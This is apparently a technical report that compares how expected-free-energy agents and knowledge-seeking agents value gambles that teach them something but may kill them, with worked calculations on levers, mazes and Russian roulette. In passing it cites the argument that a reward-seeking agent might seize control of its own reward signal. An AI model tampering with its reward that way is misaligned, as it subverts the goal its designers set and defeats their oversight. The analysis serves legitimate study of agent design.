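# Lethal gambles: expected free energy and pure information gain compared

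## Two kinds of agent and the gamble they are offered

A lethal gamble is an action that would teach an agent something about its world but might destroy the agent. For example, a forager who tastes an unfamiliar mushroom may learn whether the species is edible, but may also die. Whether an agent accepts such a gamble depends on what it values, and two formal theories of agency give different accounts of those values. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent that minimises its expected free energy, which roughly means seeking the outcomes it prefers while reducing its uncertainty. Universal reinforcement learning, a branch of mathematical AI, includes a knowledge-seeking agent (KSA), which values only information about its environment.

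Much of the standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, assumes ergodicity, which rules out lethal gambles. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, explains ergodicity as the absence of traps, so the agent can always move around freely and recover from any mistake. Expected free energy and knowledge-seeking can both be defined without ergodicity, so both apply to an agent that can die.

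### Percepts, beliefs and nats

Both theories start from the same loop. At each step the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, and the actions and percepts so far make up the history. In the gridworld from *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), the agent can step in any of four directions or stand still. It observes four bits, one per neighbouring tile, showing whether there is a wall there. Two distant tiles can produce the same four bits, so the agent cannot determine its position from these bits alone. Its position is part of the hidden state, which it has to infer.

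The agent may also not know the rules of the environment. A Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible next percept. It gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), its credence that ν is true. Its own forecast is the Bayesian mixture ξ, the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by w(ν). When a percept e arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), so weight shifts toward the hypotheses that assigned e a higher probability than the mixture did.

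In an invented example, a box has a button that makes a lamp flash red or green. The lamp flashes red 90% of the time under hypothesis A and 10% of the time under hypothesis B. An agent that gives each hypothesis a weight of 0.5 forecasts red with probability 0.5. When it presses the button and sees red, the weight of A rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9 and the weight of B falls to 0.1.

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves its holder:

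Ent(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The logarithms here are natural, so the unit of entropy is the nat. Some authors, including Aslanides, use base 2 and get bits. One bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has zero. The agent's beliefs about the box therefore had an entropy of 0.693 nats before the red flash and 0.325 after it.

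The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same possibilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of p and q. For example, the divergence of the beliefs (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.368 nats, while that of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.511 nats.

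Information gain is the expected divergence of the agent's posterior beliefs, held after the percept, from its prior beliefs. For the first press of the button it is 0.368 nats, since green would have moved the beliefs as far as red did. Entropy fell by the same amount. The two measures can differ for a single percept. If the second press gives green, the weights return to 0.5 each and entropy rises by 0.368 nats, although the beliefs have moved by a divergence of 0.511 nats. Averaged over red and green in the proportions the agent expects, the fall in entropy equals the divergence, and the second press is worth 0.146 nats by either measure. Aslanides derives a further equivalent, the average divergence of each hypothesis's forecast from the mixture's forecast, weighted by credence, so an action is informative to the extent that the live hypotheses predict different percepts.

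Noise does not count as information under this definition. If the lamp flashed red or green at random under both hypotheses, each flash would be as hard to predict as a fair coin toss, but the agent would learn nothing from it about which hypothesis was true.

### The agent that minimises expected free energy

Active inference comes from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use to describe how living things persist. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, describe an agent that maintains homeostasis, the stable internal conditions that keep it going, by staying in states that minimise surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. Friston and colleagues set out the epistemic term, the part of the theory that rewards learning, in 2015. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*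 (2016) splits the value of a plan into an extrinsic part, which concerns preferred outcomes, and an epistemic part, which is the expected information gain.

The agent's preferences take the form of a probability distribution over outcomes, called the prior preferences C. A high probability under C means that the agent wants an outcome, not that it expects it, because the agent makes predictions with a separate model. Sajid and colleagues show how to convert ordinary utilities into such a distribution by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Adding the same amount to every utility leaves C unchanged, so only the differences between utilities matter. For a creature that keeps itself alive, death would ordinarily have a very low probability under C.

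The score of a policy π, written G(π), is then

G(π) = E[−ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

where o stands for the outcomes the agent would observe, s for the hidden states and q for the agent's beliefs. The expectations run over the outcomes that the agent predicts under π. The first term is the expected surprise relative to C, and the second is the expected information gain about the hidden states. Lower is better. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give this formula and prove it equal to another common one, the sum of risk and ambiguity.

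The paper's worked example is a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left or right arm with equal probability, and a cue elsewhere reveals which. An agent that enters an arm has to stay there. The preferences give reward, no reward and loss the relative weights 3, 2 and 1. To show how the two terms of G combine, the following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses these settings to score only the next move. Going to the cue certainly yields no reward and provides 0.693 nats of information. Going straight to an arm yields reward or loss with equal probability, which is on average 0.144 nats more surprising under these preferences. It also provides 0.098 nats less information than the cue, because the result indicates where the reward is with only 98% reliability. G is therefore 0.242 nats lower for the cue.

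This sum measures disappointment and ignorance in the same unit, with no coefficient to convert one into the other. Sajid and colleagues count this as an advantage over reinforcement learning methods that need a separate parameter to balance exploration against reward, though they concede that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar part. Whoever specifies C still sets the trade-off between preferences and information. For example, doubling every utility before turning the utilities into C doubles the gaps between the logarithms of the preferences, so information counts half as much relative to them. If C is uniform, the first term is the same for every policy, and minimising G amounts to maximising information gain.

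In the version that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, the agent draws a policy at random with probability proportional to exp(−G), so it does not always take the policy with the lowest score. A policy whose G is one nat lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. In the maze, an agent that looks a single move ahead is only about 1.3 times as likely to choose the cue as a given arm.

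### The agent that wants only information

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, derives from Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more prior weight, and acts to maximise expected reward. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so it serves as a standard of rational behaviour and not as a design. It also needs someone to define the rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that an agent dependent on such a teacher is not fully autonomous, and proposed one whose goal is to explore its world completely. He placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction from which AIXI takes its beliefs. In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he added that knowledge is preferable to reward as a goal because an agent might seize control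 of its own reward signal, but it cannot fake knowledge by tampering with its inputs.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines the KL-KSA, the version of the knowledge-seeking agent that matters most for lethal gambles. It seeks information gain and so ignores noise, unlike the earlier Shannon-KSA, which seeks percepts that are hard to predict. The paper shows that the KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes.

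Formally the KL-KSA is an ordinary Bayesian planner with the reward taken out and information put in its place. As Aslanides and colleagues point out, it differs from a reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in its utility function. The value of a policy π at step t, with a horizon at step m, is

V(π) = E[IG(t) + IG(t+1) + … + IG(m)]

where IG(k) is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about its environment at step k, and the expectation follows the agent's own mixture ξ. Higher is better, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value. Aslanides and colleagues also multiply later gains by a discount factor, which the formula above leaves out.

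For the box with the lamp, a plan to press the button twice has a value of 0.368 + 0.146 = 0.514 nats. The second press is worth less because the first is expected to remove more than half of the agent's uncertainty. Without discounting, the gains add up to the entropy of the agent's present beliefs minus the entropy it expects to have left at the horizon. A plan's value therefore cannot exceed the agent's present entropy, which for the box is 0.693 nats, however many presses the plan contains.

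Both agents value information gain, but not necessarily about the same thing. In G, as van Oostrum and colleagues write it, the information is about hidden states, such as which side of the maze holds the reward. For the KL-KSA, it is about which environment the agent is in. "Policy" also has a different meaning for each agent. In active inference, it usually means a fixed sequence of future actions, and the agent takes the first action before choosing again. For the KL-KSA, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, so it can specify different responses to different percepts. The two meanings are equivalent when there is only one decision to make.

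### The lever

Both agents face the same deliberately simple gamble. Two hypotheses about the environment, A and B, are equally likely, and the agent can pull a lever or leave it alone. Pulling the lever reveals which hypothesis is true and kills the agent with probability p. Leaving it alone is safe but reveals nothing. The expected information gain about the environment from pulling the lever, I, is the full entropy of the agent's beliefs, ln 2 or 0.693 nats. No published study appears to compare both agents on the same lethal gamble, so the lever example and the figures derived from it are original.

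The agent receives the answer whether or not it dies, so the expected gain I does not depend on p. If death suppressed the answer, the expected gain would shrink to (1 − p) × 0.693 nats. The agent knows p, and p is the same under A and B, so surviving gives no evidence about which is true. Whether A or B is true can be written as a hidden state that never changes, like the side of the reward in the maze, and both agents then calculate the same information gain from the answer. For now, death means a state that the agent cannot leave. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) relates this definition to another, in which the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one.

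We also assume that the agent has no preference between seeing A, seeing B and seeing nothing, so C gives all three equal probability, whether the agent is alive or dead. This assumption can change whether the agent pulls the lever. Suppose instead that C gave probability 1/2 to seeing nothing and 1/4 to each answer, as someone might write it who meant to be neutral between learning and not learning. Each answer would then be ln 2 nats more surprising than seeing nothing, which would exactly cancel the 0.693 nats of information, and the agent would be indifferent to pulling a perfectly safe lever. With equal probabilities, an answer is no more surprising than seeing nothing, so apart from the information gain, any difference in G between pulling and not pulling must come from the chance of dying.

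For the agent that minimises expected free energy, death is an outcome with a probability under C, like any other. The KL-KSA has no preferences over outcomes, and its value formula has no term for death. How, then, does a chance of death lower the value of a gamble for each agent?

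## What expected free energy charges for a risk of death

An agent that minimises expected free energy (G) accounts for a chance of death through its prior preferences (C). If C gives death a lower probability than life, a policy that might kill the agent has a higher expected surprise and so a higher G. The increase depends on p and on the values in C, and information gain can offset it. A second way of writing G also shows that such an agent does not always prefer the lowest possible chance of death.

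### Two forms of the same score

The second form of G is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk here means the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, rather than danger in the everyday sense. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the outcomes once the hidden state is known.

The proof that the two forms are equal takes four lines and follows the 2026 revision of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues. Here q(o | π) is the agent's forecast of outcomes, q(o | s) is the probability of an outcome in a given state, and the expectations are over the outcomes and states the agent predicts under π.

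1. G(π) = E[−ln C(o)] − E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)]
2. G(π) = E[−ln C(o)] − E[ln q(o | s) − ln q(o | π)]
3. G(π) = E[ln q(o | π) − ln C(o)] + E[−ln q(o | s)]
4. G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ C) + E[Ent(q(o | s))]

Line 1 writes out the information gain as an average difference of logarithms. Line 2 applies Bayes' theorem, by which an outcome raises the agent's credence in a state by the same factor as the state raises the probability of the outcome. Line 3 regroups the terms. In line 4, the first term is the risk and the second is the ambiguity.

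Line 2 also shows that information gain equals the entropy of the forecast outcomes minus the ambiguity. An uncertain outcome, including whether the agent itself survives, therefore lowers G to the extent that it would reveal the hidden state.

The proof depends on two conditions. First, the beliefs q(s | o, π) must be the exact posterior. Real agents often use an approximation, and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that the formula then includes a further divergence between the approximate and true posteriors. Second, C must be a distribution over outcomes. Some versions of active inference instead define preferences over hidden states, and define G as the risk over states plus the ambiguity. When the two sets of preferences are compatible, this G is at least as large as the one above, and the two are equal if each outcome identifies the state.

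### The one-step rule

The lever shows how the charge works. An outcome now has two parts: what the agent sees (A, B or nothing) and whether it is alive. C gives the three possible sights equal probability, so each contributes ln 3 to the surprise. For a single step the scores are

G(leave) = ln 3 − ln C(alive)

G(pull) = ln 3 − (1 − p) ln C(alive) − p ln C(dead) − I

Subtracting the first from the second gives

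G(pull) − G(leave) = pΛ − I

where Λ = ln C(alive) − ln C(dead). This quantity, the survival log-odds, is what one step of being dead costs under the preferences, in nats. The agent prefers the lever when I is greater than pΛ, or equivalently when p is less than I/Λ. For now, the answer to A or B is the only information that counts.

Suppose C(dead) is 0.001, so that Λ = ln 999, or 6.91 nats. Pulling the lever yields 0.693 nats (one bit), so the agent accepts any chance of death below 10%. If C(dead) is one in a million, Λ is 13.8 nats and the agent still accepts up to 5%. This limit falls slowly because the penalty depends on the logarithm of C(dead). To make the agent refuse a one-in-a-million chance of death in exchange for one bit, C(dead) would have to be below about 10 to the power of −301,030. A programmer could store the logarithm of such a number, but few people would choose a value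 that small to represent how much an agent should dislike dying.

If C(dead) is exactly zero, Λ is infinite and the agent rejects every policy with p above zero, whatever it might learn. This works only while at least one policy is perfectly safe. Otherwise every score is infinite, and the agent cannot rank a one-in-a-billion chance of death above certain death. Some formulations do not allow C(dead) to be zero. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines the distributions in its models as giving every possibility a strictly positive probability. At the other extreme, if C(dead) equals C(alive), then Λ is zero and the agent pulls the lever even when p is 1, as a pure information-seeker might.

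Between these limits the penalty is proportional to p, as in an ordinary expected-utility calculation. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, claim that G also makes an agent avoid large losses even when the expected payoff is neutral. They recommend it for uses such as robot-assisted surgery, where mistakes can be catastrophic. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which one upper arm pays $1,000 per step, the other takes $1,000, and the bottom arm holds a cue. On their account, an agent that minimises G goes to the cue first. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and a blind try at an upper arm, because both have an expected reward of zero and both reveal where the money is.

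The formula does not appear to support this contrast. If the log preferences are 1,000, 0 and −1,000 up to a constant, a blind try averages zero on the logarithmic scale too. Both first moves also give the same 0.693 nats of information, so they have the same G. This holds whether the preferences are over outcomes or over states. The maze with weights 3, 2 and 1 did favour the cue, but only because those weights are evenly spaced as probabilities and not as logarithms. Da Costa and colleagues note that changing the loss from −1,000 to −1,001 would make the reward-seeking agents choose the cue. An agent's aversion to death therefore has to come from the numbers in C, since G adds no further caution.

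### Matching a distribution of deaths

In the form with risk and ambiguity, expected free energy G is lowest at a nonzero chance of death. Suppose that C(dead) = ε, that the agent always observes whether it is alive, and that its policies differ only in their chance of death p. The outcome fully reveals survival, which is part of the hidden state, so the ambiguity is zero. G is then the divergence of (1 − p, p) from (1 − ε, ε), which is zero when p = ε and positive otherwise. A perfectly safe policy therefore scores slightly worse than one with a chance ε of death, at −ln(1 − ε), or about ε nats.

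The other form of G explains why. A policy with a chance of death p costs pΛ in surprise but also earns information, because the agent will find out whether it survived. This information is the entropy of survival:

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

As p increases from 0, h(p) at first rises faster than pΛ, so the agent prefers a small chance of death to perfect safety. This preference lasts until p reaches about 2.7ε (more exactly, e times ε when ε is small), where h(p) and pΛ are equal again.

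The effect is slight when ε is small. If ε is 0.001, the best lethal policy beats the safe one by only 0.001 nats, which would hardly change the behaviour of an agent that draws its policies at random. A larger ε can make the agent accept serious dangers without gaining anything.

Russian roulette shows how far this can go. The following calculation is original. A revolver has six chambers and one bullet, and the agent knows this. It can fire once at itself or decline. There is no prize, and firing teaches the agent nothing about how the world works, so I is zero. The chance of death is 1/6 and the entropy of survival is

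h(1/6) = (1/6) ln 6 + (5/6) ln(6/5) = 0.451 nats

The agent counts these 0.451 nats as state information because, before firing, it does not know whether it will be alive afterwards. It plays if Λ/6 is less than 0.451 nats. This requires Λ to be below 2.70 nats, which corresponds to ε above about 0.063. When ε is 0.001, Λ/6 is 1.151 nats, and the agent prefers to decline by a margin of 0.701 nats.

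A modeller can set ε above 0.063 by accident, for example by assigning the maze's weights of 3, 2 and 1 to thriving, merely surviving and dying. If the agent's only alternative to dying is merely surviving, Λ is then ln 2, so a one-in-six chance of death carries a penalty of 0.116 nats and a gain of 0.451. The agent would therefore play, as it would at any chance of death up to about 77%.

The result depends on how the modeller describes survival, and several choices remove it:

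- **Leaving survival out of the hidden state.** The model can treat life or death as a random outcome that reveals no underlying state. The 0.451 nats then count as ambiguity, which cancels the bonus. G rises by pΛ, and the agent refuses roulette for any ε below one half.
- **Counting only model information.** If the information term covers only what the agent learns about which environment it is in, survival earns nothing, because the agent already knew the odds.
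- **Making death much less preferred.** At p = 1/6, any ε below 0.063 is enough. A smaller ε moves the range of attractive dangers closer to zero, and only an ε of zero removes it.

Placing the preferences on states does not help when the agent observes its own death, because the two versions of G are equal in that case. The same bonus also affects gambles that teach the agent something. When ε is 0.001, counting survival as state information raises the highest risk of death the agent accepts at the lever from 10% to 16.5%.

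### Longer lives and imperfect choices

Agents usually plan over several steps, and G adds up the scores of all of them. If the agent dies at the first of T steps and stays dead, it pays Λ at every step, for a total of TΛ. It also loses the remaining information K, which it expected to gain by safe means if it lived. Assume that K is the same whether or not the agent pulls the lever, and leave the entropy of survival aside. The agent then prefers the lever when

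I > p(TΛ + K)

With ε at 0.001 and ten steps, the penalty for death is 69.1 nats, and the agent accepts up to about a 1% chance of death at the lever, down from 10% with a single step. The lost information makes little difference here, since a K of 2 nats lowers the limit only from 1.00% to 0.98%. K matters more when Λ is small.

This rule assumes C applies separately at each step. Da Costa and colleagues also allow preferences over whole paths, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose such a model gives dying a probability of 0.001 per step and treats death as permanent. The path on which the agent dies at once has a probability of 0.001, because every later step follows with certainty. Over ten steps, the penalty for dying at once is about 6.9 nats instead of 69, so planning further ahead no longer makes the agent much more careful.

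A longer horizon does not necessarily prevent roulette either. As Wei (2024) explains in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the standard calculation forecasts each step without considering what the agent will have observed along the way. An agent that plans to fire the revolver therefore forecasts a one-in-six chance of being dead at every step, and each time the calculation adds another 0.451 nats for finding out whether it survived. Both the penalty for death and the information bonus are multiplied by T, so the threshold for ε stays at 0.063. If the agent instead carried its observations forward, it would receive the bonus only once, while the penalty would still be multiplied by T. With ten steps, it would play only if ε were above 0.43.

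A further risk arises if the agent picks each policy with probability proportional to exp(−G), because every policy with a finite score then has some chance of being chosen. In the simplest case, the agent makes a single-step choice between certain life and certain death, and learns nothing from either. exp(−G) then equals C(alive) for one policy and C(dead) for the other, so the agent chooses death with probability ε. With one safe action, 100 certainly fatal ones, and ε = 0.001, it would choose a fatal action 9% of the time.

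Roulette is worse because the scores are closer together. With ε at 0.001 and one step, declining is better by 0.701 nats, but the agent still plays with a probability of 33%. Over ten steps, the probability falls to about one in 1,100 if the calculation credits survival at every step, and to about one in 64,000 if it credits survival once. Da Costa and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent executes the most likely action, and they reserve random choice for modelling the behaviour of real creatures. Taking the policy with the lowest G removes this source of danger, but it also makes small differences in G decisive. One of these differences slightly favours a chance of death near ε over perfect safety.

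### Where the formula comes from

How much these results matter depends partly on whether an agent has any reason to minimise G in particular. The traditional argument starts from variational free energy, which measures how poorly an agent's beliefs and model fit the percepts it has already received. According to the free energy principle, everything about an organism changes to minimise this quantity. An organism should therefore expect to choose policies that will minimise it in the future, and researchers identified this future quantity with G.

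Millidge and colleagues dispute that last step. They extend variational free energy to future percepts as directly as they can and call the result the free energy of the future. It compares the agent's preferences with the beliefs it would hold after a percept, whereas G uses the beliefs it holds before. This change removes the reward for learning. They show that G equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so G rewards information by construction. In their account, an agent that minimised the free energy of the future would seek its preferred outcomes while exploring as little as possible. Such an agent would refuse the lever at any p above zero if it preferred life to death.

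"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. It keeps the information gain and equals G minus the ambiguity, which leaves only the risk over outcomes in the first form of G derived above. The new objective therefore matches distributions even more strictly than G does. It also undoes one remedy for roulette, which was to treat survival as a random outcome outside the hidden state so that the ambiguity in G cancels the 0.451-nat bonus. Without the ambiguity, the bonus returns, and the agent again plays when ε is above 0.063.

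Defenders of G reply that it follows from physics. Da Costa and colleagues begin with a probability distribution P over everything that an agent and its environment will do. Let a stand for the agent's future actions, s for the path of the environment and o for the observations, all given the past. By the rules of probability,

−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s, o | a) − ln P(s, o, a)]

where the expectation is over what would follow from a. They then assume a "precise" agent, for which a sufficiently detailed path of the environment fixes what the agent observes and does. They defend this assumption on the grounds that bodies as large as people obey classical mechanics. Two of the terms then become the logarithm of one, which is zero, and the equation reduces to

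−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s | a) − ln P(s, o)]

The right-hand side is G, with P(s, o) as the preferences. The more probable an action is, the lower its G.

The derivation works because it gives "preferences" a special meaning. P(s, o) is the probability of each course of events before anyone specifies the agent's actions, and it is interpreted as what the agent prefers. On this reading, ε is how often creatures of a certain kind die, and an agent whose chance of death is ε is behaving typically for its kind. That is a reasonable description of a population, but it gives a designer no reason to build an agent that treats a death rate of ε as better than zero.

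Death poses another problem for the physical argument. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues restrict the theory to systems that persist for the period of interest and return to a steady state after a disturbance, and they identify the agent's preferences with that steady state. The theory can describe how a creature behaves while it lives, but a gamble that might kill it falls outside the conditions of the derivation, because a dead agent does not return to its steady state.

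Champion and colleagues raise the related problem that one physical argument unifies the different forms of G only when states almost completely determine observations. In that case ambiguity is close to zero, and risk over states equals risk over outcomes. Proponents keep the ambiguity term in applications so that the agent will seek out unambiguous states, but the derivation does not need it. Most exploration problems involve noisy observations, which this argument does not cover.

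Outside that special case, the choice between preferences over outcomes and preferences over states remains unsettled. In the original version of their paper, Champion and colleagues (2024) posed the problem of deriving four common formulations of G from one definition. All four follow from risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, but no one had justified that definition from first principles. Risk over states plus ambiguity does have a justification, but only two of the four can be derived from it.

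The first option also restricts what an agent can prefer. Preferences over states imply preferences over outcomes, because each state produces outcomes with known probabilities. The paper's example has two states and two outcomes, and each state produces its usual outcome 60% of the time. Giving the first outcome a preferred probability of 0.8 would require preferences over states of 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. The outcome's preferred probability can only be between 0.4 and 0.6.

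The same restriction can limit the penalty for signs of death. Suppose a warning light always comes on when the agent has received a fatal dose, but also comes on 1% of the time when it hasn't. However strongly the agent prefers safe states, its preferred probability of seeing the light cannot fall below 1%. Seeing the light can therefore be at most 4.6 nats more surprising than not seeing it, so the agent cannot have an absolute veto on seeing it.

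Champion and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that an agent "cannot have arbitrary prior preferences over observations". In the revision, they limit this claim to models that need preferences over both outcomes and states. They add that ordinary implementations can use either kind alone and still plan coherently. They leave open whether the two kinds lead to different behaviour, but a lethal gamble can be a case where they do. For example, a poison might doom the agent with probability 1/6 but cause no symptoms within the planning period. With preferences over outcomes, the poison adds nothing to expected free energy, because the agent cannot tell the doomed state from the healthy one. With preferences over states and ε at 0.001, the poison adds 0.701 nats, the same as a revolver whose result the agent can see.

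Wei takes G as given and compares it with the Bayes-optimal policy of reinforcement learning, which earns the highest expected reward under the agent's uncertainty. For this comparison, he treats the logarithm of C as the reward. The Bayes-optimal agent places no separate value on information and explores when what it learns will help it earn more later. Wei also considers a naive agent that plans as if it would never learn from future observations, and shows that adding information gain to its reward brings it closer to the Bayes-optimal policy. He proves a bound on the remaining regret, which is the reward the agent loses by not following that policy. In this account, information gain is a substitute for the later benefits of knowing something.

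Information gain can overstate or understate the value of an answer. At the lever, knowing whether A or B is true never helps the agent get anything it prefers. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore refuse any chance of death, while the agent that minimises G accepts up to 10% when ε is 0.001. Wei warns that information gain can "distract" an agent from its task in this way. Suppose instead that the answer identifies which of two wells contains a fatal poison, and that the agent must drink from one of them at the next step. The answer would let it avoid a one-in-two chance of death, which is worth Λ/2, or 3.45 nats, for a single step. The information gain is still 0.693 nats, so unless the agent can plan to act on what it learns, G gives the answer only a fifth of its value.

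## What a pure information-seeker loses by dying

A KL-KSA has no preferences over outcomes, so its only reason to stay alive is that a dead agent cannot learn. If it expects to gain K nats by safe means over the rest of its life, a chance p of dying now reduces its expected information gain by pK nats. The agent is therefore cautious while it has much left to learn and becomes reckless as the safe sources of information run out.

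### The value of a policy in full

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the value of a policy as one sum over everything the agent might observe up to step m, the end of its lifetime. In nats, the value is

V(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_e ν(e | π) ln [ν(e | π)/ξ(e | π)]

where e is a complete sequence of percepts from now to step m, w(ν) is the agent's present credence in hypothesis ν, and ξ is the mixture. This value equals the sum of expected falls in entropy given earlier, so two presses of the button on the box are still worth 0.514 nats.

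Death affects the value only through the agent's percepts. In the MIRI interview, Orseau gives the example of an anvil falling on an agent's body. The agent can foresee that the anvil would destroy its sensors and effectors. From then on, every hypothesis predicts the same unchanging percept, so the ratio of ν to ξ stays as it was at the moment of death, and the remaining steps add nothing to the sum.

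### Pulling the lever now or never

Suppose first that the agent must pull the lever now or never, and that it gets the answer even if it dies. K concerns questions unrelated to A and B, so pulling the lever does not change how much there is to learn elsewhere. The two values are

V(never) = K

V(now) = I + (1 − p)K

The KL-KSA prefers the lever when I > pK. This rule and the figures derived from it below are original to this report. The corresponding rule for expected free energy over T steps was I > p(TΛ + K), which reduces to the KL-KSA's rule when the survival log-odds Λ is zero. An agent that minimises G and has no preference between being alive and dead therefore treats this gamble as a KL-KSA would.

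With I at 0.693 nats and K at 2 nats, the KL-KSA accepts any chance of death below 35%. If it could safely settle ten other yes-or-no questions, K would be 6.93 nats and the limit would be 10%. The single-step agent that gave death a preferred probability of 0.001 happens to have about the same limit. But Λ stays fixed as the agent learns, while K usually shrinks. Once K falls below 0.693 nats, the KL-KSA pulls the lever even if it is certain to die.

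That last result depends on the agent getting the answer even if it dies. If it gets the answer only when it survives, pulling the lever has an expected value of (1 − p)(I + K), and the agent accepts when p is less than I/(I + K). With K at 2 nats, the limit falls from 35% to 26%. Certain death then has no value, but an agent with nothing else to learn still accepts any p below 1, including a 99.9% chance of death for an expected 0.0007 nats.

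### Saving the dangerous test for last

An agent that can choose when to take a risk does not have to give up K. Suppose it has two safe tests and one lethal test. Each answers a separate yes-or-no question worth 0.693 nats. The lethal test kills the agent with probability 0.5 and gives its answer only if the agent survives. There is time for all three tests, and the agent does not discount later information.

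If the agent takes the lethal test first, it has an even chance of learning everything and an even chance of learning nothing:

0.5 × 3 × 0.693 = 1.04 nats

If it takes the lethal test last, it is certain to get both safe answers:

2 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 1.73 nats

Taking the lethal test between the safe ones yields 1.39 nats, the same as never taking it. Taking it first yields only 1.04 nats, so an agent that had to choose between taking it first and never taking it would refuse. If the agent can wait, it takes the test at the end, when it has no more information to lose by dying. Waiting does not make the test safer, so in this case the option to wait raises the agent's chance of death from zero to 50%.

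The same reasoning covers any number of independent tests. Whenever a lethal test comes just before a safe one, swapping them raises the value of the plan, because the agent then gets the safe answer whether or not it survives the lethal test. When several tests are lethal and give answers only on survival, the best order runs from the highest value of (1 − p)I/p to the lowest. For example, a test worth 0.693 nats with a 10% chance of death should come before one worth 3 nats with a 50% chance. That order yields 1.97 nats, while the reverse order yields 1.81.

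The agent has no reason to wait if the danger is the only route to more information. Suppose going through a door kills the agent with probability p. The agent has ten steps to live and can learn 1 nat per step outside, or 3 nats per step in the room behind the door. Going through takes one step and teaches it nothing. If p is 0.1, going through at once yields an expected 0.9 × 9 × 3 = 24.3 nats, against 10 for staying outside. The agent expects to learn less the longer it delays, so it goes through immediately. It would do so for any p below about 63%, even though dying would forfeit the 10 nats it could have learned safely.

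### Discounting and short horizons

Discounting gives the agent a reason to take the best information early. Let L be what a lethal test yields on survival and S what one safe test yields, and suppose that the agent multiplies the value of information by γ for each step of delay. The lethal test should come before the safe one when

(1 − p)L(1 − γ) > S(1 − γ + γp)

If the tests are equally informative, the lethal test never comes first for any chance of death p above zero, so discounting alone does not change the order in the example with three tests. When p is 0.5, the lethal test must be more than 3 times as informative as a safe test to come first if the discount factor γ is 0.5, and more than 11 times as informative if γ is 0.9. The required ratio grows without limit as γ approaches 1. It is much lower when p is small. With a 1% chance of death and γ at 0.9, a lethal test that is about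 10% more informative than the safe ones comes first.

Safe sources can also become less informative with use. The second press of the button on the box is worth 0.146 nats, down from 0.368 for the first. In the MIRI interview, Orseau said the KL-KSA would probably not stay with one source of information for too long and might leave it to explore before coming back. This habit can kill the agent if the alternative is lethal. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a separate test with a 10% chance of death answers a question worth 0.693 nats if the agent survives. By the inequality above, the agent presses the button once, takes the lethal test, and returns to the box only if it survives.

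A short horizon can have a similar effect, because the agent ignores whatever it could learn beyond it. Suppose the lethal test has a 50% chance of death but yields 2.08 nats if the agent survives, three times as much as a safe test. An agent that looks one step ahead compares an expected 1.04 nats from the lethal test with 0.693 from a safe one, and takes the lethal test immediately. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes a safe test first and then the lethal one, for an expected total of 1.73 nats, compared with 1.39 for the reverse order.

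The agent's behavior also depends on whether the horizon is a fixed date or moves forward with the agent. Leike and Hutter allow the end of the lifetime, m, to depend on the current step. With a fixed m, the undiscounted agent takes the lethal test at the last step. If m is always two steps away, the agent plans at every step to take a safe test now and the lethal test next. After the safe test it makes the same plan again, so it never takes the lethal test while safe tests remain.

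### Whether the information can run out

The entropy of the agent's current beliefs is an upper limit on K, as it is on the value of any plan. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, an agent whose weights over them have finite entropy expects to gain only a finite amount of information, and the amount left to gain shrinks as it learns.

The KL-KSA in its most general form uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer can approximate. The weight halves with each additional bit in the environment's shortest description. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves that priors of this kind over finite strings of bits have infinite entropy. If the entropy were finite, one could multiply each string's weight by the length of its shortest description and rescale the results to get another distribution that a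 computer can approximate from below. By definition, a universal prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the weight that any such distribution gives it. But the ratio of the new weight to the prior's weight grows without limit as descriptions get longer, so no fixed fraction would be small enough, and the entropy must be infinite.

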